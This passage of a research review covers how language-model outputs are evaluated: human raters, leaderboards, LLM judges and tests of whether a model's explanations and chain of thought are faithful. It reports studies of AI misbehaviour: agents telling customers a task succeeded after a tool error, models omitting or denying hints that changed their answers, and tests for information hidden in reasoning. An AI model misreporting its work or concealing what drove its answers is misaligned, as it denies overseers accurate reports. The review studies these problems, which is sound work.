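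The researchers also tested the models on Natural Questions, the set of questions typed into Google that earlier sections used. ChatGPT answered 31% correctly.

| Model | Before training | After training on general ChatGPT conversations | After training on ChatGPT's answers to similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17% | 10% | 22% |
| 13 billion parameters | 20% | 15% | 27% |

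After training on general conversations, the models picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT used a list, the imitation model also used one 81% of the time, up from 13% before training, and the share of its outputs with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked to compare two machine-learning algorithms, it copied ChatGPT's layout of an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its answer was completely wrong, while ChatGPT's was mostly correct.

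The crowd ratings and benchmark scores came from different prompts, so the study doesn't directly show that raters overlooked errors in the answers they saw. The fall in accuracy may also be partly artificial, because conversational training makes models wordier and the benchmark uses exact-match grading. But the imitators also failed to improve on multiple-choice knowledge tests and coding tests, so the good ratings can't have come from a general gain in ability.

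### Asking about faithfulness directly

An evaluator could avoid general impressions by giving raters the source document and asking only whether a summary is faithful to it. Benchmarks usually count a summary as unfaithful if even one sentence is unsupported. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether the labels in four benchmarks follow this rule. They suspected that annotators accept a summary when most of its sentences are right.

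Since the benchmarks had only one label per summary, the researchers had five judge models decide whether the source supported each sentence. They then combined the verdicts by taking either the minimum or the mean, as automatic checkers do. If annotators follow the strict rule, their labels should correlate better with the minimum. These are the correlations for the largest judge:

| Benchmark | Minimum | Mean | Judges whose mean fits the labels better |
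|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact, CNN/DailyMail part | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| AggreFact, other datasets | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

The differences of 0.01 and 0.02 are far smaller than their margins of error. Only HaluEval, with 20,000 examples, gives a statistically clear result for every judge, and its labels may not reflect human judgement at all. They probably depend on how each summary was produced, with reference summaries from news sites labelled faithful and deliberately distorted ones labelled hallucinated.

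Errors by the judge models could also favour the mean, because a single false alarm sets the minimum to 0 but barely moves the mean. Zhang and colleagues checked this by labelling 492 sentences by hand. They calculated that the judges' error rates were too low for false alarms to be the whole explanation.

People seem to let some local errors pass even when faithfulness is the question, though how often varies greatly between datasets. In the AggreFact datasets outside CNN/DailyMail, 40% of the summaries labelled faithful had at least one sentence that every judge marked unsupported, compared with between 2% and 14% on the other three benchmarks. An annotator manually reviewed 78 such sentences across all four benchmarks and confirmed 61 as unfaithful.

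These labels are also the standard for evaluating automatic checkers. If annotators forgive one bad sentence in a mostly good summary, a checker that averages its sentence scores can match their labels more closely than one that applies the definition correctly.

### Experts and lay readers

Experts should catch more errors, at least when they have time to look. Chiang and colleagues tested this on Arena votes by having graduate students rejudge a sample of comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and weaker models. The students didn't know which model had written which answer, and they checked facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per comparison.

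| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Agreement of crowd with each expert | Agreement between experts | GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, crowd | GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, each expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8%, 77.8% | 89.8% | 81.2% | 89.4%, 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8%, 83.1% | 79.4% | 76.3% | 82.5%, 89.4% |

The paper attributes the crowd's lower agreement mostly to crowd raters making mistakes and overlooking factual errors. This fits the comparison with Llama, where the experts agreed with each other much more than with the crowd. But in the comparison with GPT-3.5, the crowd agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other. Both groups preferred GPT-4-Turbo, though the crowd understated its win rate by 6 to 13 percentage points.

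Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, compared 9 AI experts with 11 lay people. The participants read conversations in which users asked why an AI system had made a prediction about a loan or a person's risk of diabetes. Each question had two answers, a stiff one from a template and a more natural one from an OpenAI model. These are average ratings out of 5:

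| | Experts, template | Experts, language model | Lay people, template | Lay people, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

Lay people and experts both found the language model's answers more plausible, but the experts rated them as less accurate. The paper's abstract reports that lay people rated them as more accurate, although the difference of 0.2 points could easily be chance (p = 0.42). It is safer to conclude only that lay people didn't share the experts' doubts.

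Even the experts' result needs caution, because the raters barely agreed about accuracy. Among the three most consistent raters in each group, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.02 for experts and 0.04 for lay people, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The model failed most clearly when explaining how much each piece of personal data had influenced a prediction. It sometimes misread the direction of the bars in a chart, and experts rated these answers 2.35 for accuracy, compared with 4.55 for the template's. Lay people also rated the model's answers lower, 3.29 against 3.91, but the difference wasn't significant. The template answers referred to the chart on the screen, which may have helped lay people check them.

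Preferences appear to respond to correctness when readers can work through an answer. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) analysed votes on answers to maths and logic questions from Chatbot Arena and from MT-Bench, a smaller test set. They scored each answer on 12 qualities and trained a model to predict the votes from these scores. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the strongest predictors. However, the scores came from judge models and the researchers, and may not reliably distinguish correct arguments from merely plausible ones.

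### When crowds and experts produce the same ranking

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a larger study, offers a partial defence of crowd preferences. It used 10,461 comparisons between six models, each labelled by two crowdworkers and two experts. The two experts disagreed with each other on half of the comparisons, so Jha focused on 2,885 comparisons on which the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts.

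Even on these relatively easy cases, crowdworkers and experts reached different verdicts 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet the six models ranked in the same order under both sets of labels. Averaging each model's results largely cancels out disagreements in opposite directions. Using experts instead of crowdworkers typically changed a model's win rate by about two percentage points, less than most gaps between neighbouring models.

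Jha considers this weak evidence that rankings are robust, because luck played a part. Two of the models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. He also estimated how likely at least one change of position would be on longer leaderboards, with the models spread evenly over the same range of win rates:

| Models on the leaderboard | Chance that the order changes |
|---|---|
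| 6 | 28% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 20 | 99.97% |

The estimate assumes that the changes in win rate are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, and six models are hardly enough to confirm this. The general point still holds because having more models in the same range makes the gaps between them smaller. Crowd votes are probably reliable enough for a company choosing between two models with very different scores, but if a researcher uses individual votes as labels, those labels will contain all the disagreement among voters.

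Matching rankings also don't show that either group rewards accuracy, since both may be responding to the same surface cues.

### Length, formatting and public leaderboards

Raters generally prefer longer answers. In Hosking and colleagues' data, quality scores rose with length until repetition became a problem. A model can therefore rank higher on a preference leaderboard by writing longer answers, or perhaps by adding headings and lists, without becoming more accurate.

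Style control tries to remove this advantage by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B + γ·z))

Here z measures how the two answers differ in style, and γ is how strongly voters respond to that difference. The fitting procedure estimates γ together with the models' scores. A leaderboard can include several such terms, for example one each for length, headings, lists and bold text.

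Suppose that in 100 of the 200 votes between A and B, A's answer was much longer (z = 1), and in the other 100 the answers were equally long (z = 0). A won 75% of the first group and 55% of the second, counting ties as before. The model then gives

ξ_A − ξ_B = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

γ = ln(0.75 / 0.25) − 0.20 ≈ 0.90

On the Elo scale, A's lead shrinks from 108 points to 35. The rest of the original lead came from length.

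The correction can go too far. If A's longer answers were also more complete, voters had a good reason to prefer them, and the formula can't distinguish this from a taste for long answers. It can also miss style features that nobody measures. Assertiveness is harder to count than headings, and Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an output seemed and its overall quality score. Removing the effect of length also doesn't help voters notice false claims.

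Style can account for much of a model's ranking. *VisionArena* (2024), a study of votes on models that answer questions about images, attributes the top rating among open models largely to response style rather than capability.

In April 2025 a dispute over Meta's Llama 4 drew wider attention to the problem. Meta advertised the high Arena score of a version of its Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation. The version that developers could download ranked far lower when Arena tested it. Meta's announcement called the high-scoring version experimental, but Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. Both scores may have accurately measured what voters liked, but a developer who downloaded Llama 4 because of the first score got a different model.

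A company can also gain from chance by testing many versions. If it enters ten equally good variants, each with a standard error of 10 points, and publishes only the best result, that score will be about 15 points too high on average. Publishing selectively breaks the Bradley-Terry model's assumption of unbiased sampling, even if every vote is honest.

Preference leaderboards were still widely cited in 2026, but small differences between models on them deserve little weight. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites research from the same year in which removing a handful of votes could change which model ranked first. Jha's estimates suggest that hiring different raters would often change the order of a long leaderboard too.

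Chen and colleagues studied how voting changed over time, using 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that had stayed the same throughout. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among 14 pairs that voters had judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, so voters became harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better.

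The rise also appeared among votes from the same internet address, so a change in who was voting is unlikely to explain it. Voters may have raised their expectations as better models appeared, or learned to notice more flaws. Harder prompts could also have contributed. The researchers controlled for several measures of difficulty, but the data didn't include the prompts.

A company that tracks its share of thumbs-up ratings could therefore see that share fall even if its product has not changed. Chen and colleagues propose keeping some unchanged models in the evaluation as a reference. When they used votes on other unchanged models to correct for the shift, the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

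## Language models as judges of quality

Collecting human votes is slow, so developers often use a language model instead. The model takes a question and one or more answers, then returns a score or a preference. Unlike the checkers that compare a text with its source, it usually grades overall quality, which can include accuracy, completeness, tone and layout.

### What goes into a judge's prompt

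The prompt contains the material to grade and a rubric, which describes what counts as good. A rubric can be one line, such as "choose the more helpful answer", or a detailed scale with a description of each grade.

A language model judge, like a human rater, can score each answer separately or pick the better of two. Comparing every pair of ten models takes 45 comparisons per question, so tests often compare each model with one fixed baseline instead. The choice of baseline then matters, because a judge's preferences can be circular. It may prefer text A to B, B to C, and C to A.

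Arena-Hard-Auto, a popular test with 500 questions, combines several of these choices:

1. The judge writes its own answer to the question.
2. It compares the tested model's answer with one from the baseline, an early version of GPT-4, and gives a verdict on a five-point scale.
3. It repeats the comparison with the two answers in reverse order, because judges tend to favour one position.
4. A Bradley-Terry model turns the 1,000 verdicts into a score, as on Chatbot Arena.

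Swapping the order of the answers reduces position bias but not other biases. Judges also tend to favour long answers and text in their own style, as Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) note in *Style Outweighs Substance*.

Developers may give a judge only the question and the answer, or they may add the source document, a reference answer, or the results of a tool such as a search engine or a software test.

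### A proxy for a proxy

Open-ended requests rarely have an answer key, so researchers usually test a language model judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, trace this standard to the 2023 work on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. In that work, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other, and most later work has treated high agreement as success.

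That is a sensible standard if the target is what people like. If the target is accuracy, the judge is a proxy for votes, which are themselves a proxy for accuracy. Suppose the judge's scores correlate with voters' scores at r₁, and voters' scores correlate with the target at r₂. The judge's correlation with the target can then be anything between

r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)) and r₁r₂ + √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

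Feuer and colleagues compared the scores of eight leading models on Arena-Hard-Auto, on Chatbot Arena, and on HELM and LiveBench, two collections of questions with known answers:

| | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Correlation with HELM | Correlation with LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard-Auto (judge model) | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Chatbot Arena (human votes) | – | 0.68 | 0.65 |

With r₁ = 0.81 and r₂ = 0.68, the judge's correlation with HELM could have been as low as 0.12 or as high as 0.98. A judge can therefore agree closely with voters and still correlate only weakly with HELM. The judge's actual correlation with HELM was 0.40, lower than the voters' correlation with HELM.

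The paper's abstract states that judge preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following, but this is too strong given correlations of 0.40 and 0.51. With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.51 runs from about −0.3 to 0.9, so chance could explain the judge's apparent disadvantage.

### Style and substance in 2024

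For a larger test, Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench ("Substance Outweighs Style") from 19 existing benchmarks. It has 152,380 items with known answers and covers world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They used it on small models, each with 8 billion parameters, before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The rows are named after the data used for each model's earlier training:

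| Earlier training data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The judge's score rose each time, while world knowledge fell by one or two points. The Magpie model's judge score more than doubled, and the model became safer. But a developer who saw only the judge's score would have expected a much better model and missed the loss of knowledge. The changes in instruction following were within the margin of error.

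To find out what the judges were rewarding, Feuer and colleagues asked four of them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate five qualities and give an overall verdict. Across the tested models, the ratings for style correlated almost perfectly with the overall scores (0.999). The correlation was 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and only 0.11 for conciseness. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges prioritize style. But the correlation for correctness is also high, and the same judge gave all the ratings, so the halo effect seen in human raters could explain much of this pattern.

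Another experiment is more convincing. The researchers altered all the answers of the highest-scoring model, one kind of change at a time, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again:

| Change to the answers | Fall in the judge's score |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

Sarcasm lowered the model's score about seven times as much as inserting a factual error into every answer. The comparison is a little unfair, because sarcasm changed the whole text while each error changed only one fact. The judge also had no source or answer key, so it may have missed many of the errors rather than detecting them and giving them little weight.

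Replacing Arena-Hard-Auto's carefully chosen questions with ones from non-technical Reddit forums hardly changed the ranking of models, which suggests that the scores depended only modestly on subject knowledge. Judge models have also given high scores to outputs with no real content.

### What drives newer judges

A judge may pass a wrong answer because it didn't detect the error, or because it detected the error but gave more weight to something else. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes. They collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets and had 21 judges choose the better answer in each pair. The judges also decided which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as verbosity or factual accuracy. They made each attribute comparison with the answers in both orders, which took 182.7 million model calls.

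The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts each judge's choices from its own attribute verdicts:

P(judge prefers A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Here d is 1 if the judge found more of an attribute in answer A in both orders, −1 if it found more in B in both orders, and 0 otherwise. The weight w measures how strongly the attribute predicts the choice, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The table gives the size of selected weights, scaled so that the average attribute has a weight of 1. It also shows how often two judges agreed on which answer had more of each attribute.

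| Attribute | Size of weight | Agreement, all pairs | Agreement when the judges chose different winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 5.4 | 92% | 92% |
| Correctness of the final answer | 3.9 | 88% | 66% |
| Hallucination rate | 2.3 | 89% | 89% |
| Conciseness | 1.3 | 77% | 77% |
| Factual accuracy | 1.2 | 83% | 64% |
| Verbosity | 0.8 | 93% | 93% |
| Formatting | 0.4 | 85% | 85% |

Harmfulness and hallucination counted against an answer. Correctness of the final answer counted about five times as much as verbosity and nearly ten times as much as formatting. This weighting looks much better than the 2024 results.

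However, these weights measure the effect of perceived correctness. A judge that mistakes a confident answer for a correct one would still appear to value correctness. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more accurate only 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of this disagreement is inevitable, because judges that disagree about accuracy have a good reason to choose different winners. Style is also spread over many attributes, and their combined influence could be larger than the weight in any single row.

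Priorities varied between judges. Gemma 3 27B gave empathy more weight than correctness, and formatting had the largest positive weight for Mistral Small. The two smallest judges chose the second answer about 80% of the time, even after the researchers swapped the order.

The paper's main claim is that judges share a "hidden consensus" about attributes even when they choose different winners. When two of the 19 larger judges disagreed on the winner, they still agreed on attributes 85.9% of the time. But this figure counts only the attributes on which each judge gave the same verdict in both presentation orders, about 22% of the total. Using only the first verdict reduces agreement to 69.5%, so much of the consensus comes from leaving out unstable verdicts.

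Cao and colleagues also show how much a judge's apparent quality depends on the labels. Always choosing the more verbose answer matched 79% of the labels in Nectar, which come from AI preferences, but only 27% in PPE Best-of-K, which uses benchmark labels. The judges matched an average of 66.5% of the reference labels across all the datasets, and learning new weights from each dataset's labels raised this to 72.0%.

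The 21 judges included recent models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but no GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The study also used a different method than Feuer and colleagues did, so it doesn't show that judges have improved since 2024. Repeating the edits to facts and tone with current judges would test this more directly.

### What a judge can verify

Some errors can't be detected from the answer alone. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) describe a user who asked an assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't contain enough information. A judge given only this answer flagged no errors in three separate runs. When the researchers added the passages, the judge flagged the answer because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

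They tested this more widely with three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of statements labelled as supported or unsupported by a source, the judges' balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The worst judge with the source was far better than the best judge without it. A developer with a limited budget should probably provide the source before paying for a stronger judge.

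What a judge can verify depends on what it receives. Suppose it has to assess an assistant that reports on the court's ruling and also carries out tasks:

| The judge has | It can check | It can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and answer | Contradictions within the answer, and facts it already knows | Whether the court upheld the ban, if it hasn't learned this |
| The news item | Whether the item supports the answer | Whether the reporter was right |
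| A reference answer | Whether the answer matches it | Whether a different answer is also acceptable |
| A test result or database record | Whether the task succeeded | Anything the test doesn't cover |

In the first case, the judge mostly assesses how the answer reads. A stronger model can recall more facts, but it has no access to the text of a private contract or the passages an assistant retrieved.

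A reference answer can also mislead a judge. On news summaries, giving the judge the source article raised its precision, the share of its reported errors that were real. Adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. The judge may have treated the reference as the only acceptable summary and marked true statements missing from the reference as errors. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

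Given only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge found 98% of the errors that it found with the full text. Hiding the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered its detection rate by 2 to 5 percentage points.

Feedback from a poorly informed judge can make answers worse. In one experiment, a model revised its answers in response to complaints from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions. The share of instructions it followed fell from 84% to 70%, while simply telling it to revise raised the share to 87%. The damage was nearly as large in a follow-up where the judge saw the user's request, as most real judges do, but not the detailed constraints.

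Kumar and colleagues wrote down numerical predictions from a theory of control systems before running these tests. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the standard they had set, so their measurements are more useful than the theory.

### Agents that report success

Judges also grade AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. An agent may tell a customer that it has booked a flight when the booking system returned an error. The best check is to look at the booking database, but this is not always possible, and testing an agent in a live system may be unsafe if the test issues a real refund. In these cases the judge has only the transcript, which may end with a polite confirmation even if the task failed.

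Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, measured how often a judge passes failed runs on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for shops and airlines. It determines success by comparing the final database with the correct one. They started with a generic rubric and improved it as follows:

1. The judge grades a set of runs whose true outcomes are known.
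2. A model reads the cases that the judge got wrong, with their true outcomes, and rewrites the rubric to describe the visible signs of success or failure.
3. The researchers test the new rubrics on other runs and keep the one that agrees best with the true outcomes.

The final rubric had five criteria, including whether the agent had completed the request and whether its tools had returned errors. These are the results on 62 new runs:

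| Rubric | Failed runs passed (of 52) | Successful runs passed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 9 | 2 |
| Generic, with four graded examples | 17 | 3 |
| Rewritten using true outcomes | 6 | 2 |

The false positive rate fell by one third, from 17.3% to 11.5%, though the paper describes the reduction as "roughly half". The difference comes from only three runs. In one of them, the agent told the customer that the booking was successful after the booking tool had returned a message that the payment amount didn't add up, and the generic judge passed the run with high confidence.

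A difference of three runs could easily be chance (p = 0.25). The improvement almost disappeared on WebShop, a shopping simulation, where the judge passed 23 of 47 failed runs with the generic rubric and 22 with the new one.

Quinn and colleagues argue that false passes matter most because they put broken agents into use, while a wrongly failed run only has to be repeated. But having few false passes doesn't make a judge accurate, since a judge that failed every run would have none. With either rubric, their judge, Qwen2.5-7B, recognised only 2 of the 10 successes, so its balanced accuracy was barely better than guessing, at 0.51 with the generic rubric and 0.54 with the new one. Qwen2.5-7B is small and, by 2026 standards, old, and a stronger judge might make better use of the same criteria.

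### Consistent judges and divided examiners

Judges still have clear advantages over many alternatives. They recognise paraphrases, and in *The Illusion of Progress*, when a judge flagged an answer as wrong, it was correct far more often than ROUGE was. They also cost little to run, and many apply stable priorities. When Cao and colleagues estimated the 19 larger judges' weights separately on each half of their data, the reliability of the weights was between 0.91 and 0.99.

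Human experts are not a perfect standard either. Akarajaradwong and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which two committees of the NeurIPS conference reviewed the same 166 papers. Each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

Their own study used essays for a mock Thai bar exam. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council and 26 judge models graded the same 15 answers. All of them had the question, the official answer and the grading rules. The table shows agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, among the examiners and among three leading judges (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro):

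| Answers | Examiners | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Questions 1 and 3 (10 answers) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Question 2 (5 answers) | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| All 15 | 0.36 | 0.77 |

The examiners were as consistent as the judges except on question 2. Three answers to that question reached the right conclusion but didn't cite the section of the law that decided the case. The rules don't specify how to grade this omission. One examiner considered the reasoning unusable and gave these answers 1 or 2 points out of 10, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. The three judges detected the missing citation every time and gave between 5.5 and 7 points.

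Of the 26 judges, 22 gave these three answers an average of at least 5 points. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, with an average of 2.3, came close to the strict examiner, and even it didn't score consistently in the strict range. The judges' close agreement therefore hid a question on which qualified people disagreed. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that the usual way of choosing a judge makes this worse, because a judge that applied the strict reading would agree less with the average examiner and probably wouldn't be chosen.

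The study had only one strict examiner and three disputed answers, so it can't show whether the strict reading is common among Thai examiners. The size of the overall gap is also uncertain because the study used only fifteen answers. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in alpha runs from 0.03 to 0.76. A bar council that wanted to use such judges would first have to decide how many points to deduct for a missing citation and add that rule to the rubric.

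## Explanations of a model's own answers

A user who doubts an answer can ask the model to explain it. Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The faithfulness of these explanations is harder to test than source faithfulness, because an annotator can compare a summary with its article but can't see the model's decision process.

### What readers' approval can show

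Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because anyone who needs the explanation doesn't know how the model reached its answer and has nothing to check it against. Readers' ratings therefore measure plausibility. Explanations written by people can't serve as gold labels either, because they describe why a person would give the answer. If a model reached the right answer by a flawed method, a faithful explanation would describe that method and score poorly against the human-written ones.

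Explanations that help users make better decisions aren't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words to explain each of its answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make fewer mistakes, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

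They warn that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend. Suppose the prediction depends mostly on the defendant's postcode, but the explanation lists previous convictions. The judge would have no reason to question that explanation, whereas a garbled one would raise doubts.

### Tests that intervene

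Researchers therefore change something and observe the effect, much as they did when they planted words to test citations. There are four common interventions:

| Intervention | What researchers expect if the explanation is faithful | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or change words in the input | The answer changes when the words named in the explanation change | Each part of the input contributes independently |
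| Insert a hint | The reasoning mentions the hint if the hint changed the answer | A faithful explanation mentions every important influence |
| Cut or alter the reasoning | The answer changes | The model needs the written steps to reach its answer |
| Randomise the model's weights | The explanation changes | An explanation of a trained model depends on what it has learned |

Each assumption can fail. Suppose a news item contains both "The court upheld the ban" and "The ban stays in force." Deleting the first sentence won't change a model's answer about the ruling, even if the model relied on that sentence, because the second one is enough. The test would wrongly reject an explanation that cites the first sentence.

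If an explanation method gives the same output for a trained model and for one with random weights, it can't be explaining what the trained model learned. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, credit this test to Adebayo and colleagues (2018). The test suits methods that highlight words and run separately from the model, but it is nearly useless for explanations the model writes itself. A language model with random weights produces gibberish, so its explanation always differs from the trained model's.

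### Explanations written after the answer

*Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of self-explanation on three classification tasks, using models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In an extractive explanation, the model lists the parts of the input that mattered most. In a counterfactual explanation, it rewrites the input so that its answer would change. The explanations largely agreed with human judgement but didn't fully reflect the models' decision processes. Randl and colleagues describe the extractive explanations as the model's guess at an explanation, based on its training data.

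An earlier paper, *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), came to a similar conclusion about ChatGPT. When ChatGPT scored how much each word in a film review mattered, it gave values that a person might give, without fine gradations such as 0.6423. The paper suggests that the model had learned to imitate human explanations, which would make its scores plausible whether or not they were accurate.

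Anyone can check a counterfactual explanation. If a model's explanation is that its answer would have been different had the article read "The court lifted the ban", a developer can submit that version and see whether the answer changes. Randl and colleagues found that such edits often don't change the answer on the first try, so they had the model generate varied candidates and kept those that did. If one candidate in five works and the attempts are independent, 11 attempts give a 91% chance of finding at least one. On average, their method was 16 times faster than SHAP, a standard way to calculate how much each part of an input contributes to the output.

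In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), model size correlated at 0.87 with how often a model's edits changed its own answer. The larger models' edits also overlapped more with the words that people considered important. Human agreement and faithfulness may both improve with size, so this doesn't make agreement a good test of faithfulness.

A successful edit is also weak evidence if it changes too much. Replacing the whole article with a football report would change the answer about the court, but it wouldn't show which part of the original mattered.

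### A hint, step by step

Hint tests apply to reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the usual procedure, which works like this for the court example:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question: did the court (A) uphold the ban, (B) lift it, or (C) return the case to a lower court? It chooses A.
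2. The researchers pick one of the other options at random, here B, and add a line to the prompt: "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
3. The model reasons and answers again. If it doesn't switch to B, the researchers drop the case.
4. If it does switch, a judge model checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Suppose the new reasoning is "Opponents had argued that the ban was too broad, and courts often strike such bans down, so the answer is B." The professor appears to have changed the answer, but the reasoning doesn't mention the professor, so the test counts it as unfaithful.

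If the hint changes the answer on 40 of 100 questions, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those cases, the faithfulness rate is 10/40, or 25%. The rate excludes the other 60 questions, so a model that resists nearly every hint may get a low rate based on a few cases, even though it misled users less often overall. The test also assumes that the hint caused the switch, but an uncertain model may change its answer after any small change to the prompt.

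Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test for language models in 2023. They found that models rarely mentioned the biasing features in their prompts, even when those features had changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava got a similar result with three small models. Their hints were the professor's opinion, a hidden tag containing the answer, and black squares marking one option. The models' reasoning left out the hint in at least 80% of cases for every combination of model, dataset and hint, and in nearly all cases for the tags and squares.

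Some models deny seeing a hint rather than just failing to mention it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which reasoning models, which receive extra training to reason at length, wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and then gave the hinted answer.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a model's answer depended on its written reasoning. They altered the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model in four ways on eight multiple-choice tests.

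In the simplest test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model answer immediately. If the answer is already fixed after the first sentence, the remaining steps probably came after the decision. They also inserted a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there. One problem reads: 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four, so what share own at least four? The right answer is 0.30 × 0.24, or 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%. The mistake carried through to the answer, so the model was using its written steps. (Lanham and colleagues cite this as a case of the model picking the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%.)

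They summarised each test with a number, roughly the average share of answers that changed across all the points where they could cut or corrupt the reasoning. A value of 0 means that cutting or corrupting the reasoning never changed the answer.

| Test | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Effect of cutting | Effect of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
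| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy. The ARC Easy figure was almost bound to be low because the model was right 96% of the time with or without reasoning. Two correct answers to the same question are identical, so the answers could differ in at most about 8% of cases. How often reasoning changes the answer therefore depends partly on how easy the questions are. A model that knows the answer before reasoning may still describe accurately why that answer is right.

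This also complicates the paper's finding that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks, since larger models can answer more questions without that reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) points out that the finding came from a single family of models. In that family, measured faithfulness rose up to 13 billion parameters and then fell.

The other two tests checked whether the reasoning text helped the model in ways unrelated to its meaning. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, so extra computing time alone doesn't explain why reasoning helps. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy about the same, which suggests that the model wasn't hiding information in its choice of words. Lanham and colleagues stress that each test can rule out only one kind of failure, so passing all four doesn't prove that reasoning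 is faithful.

### Three classifiers, three faithfulness rates

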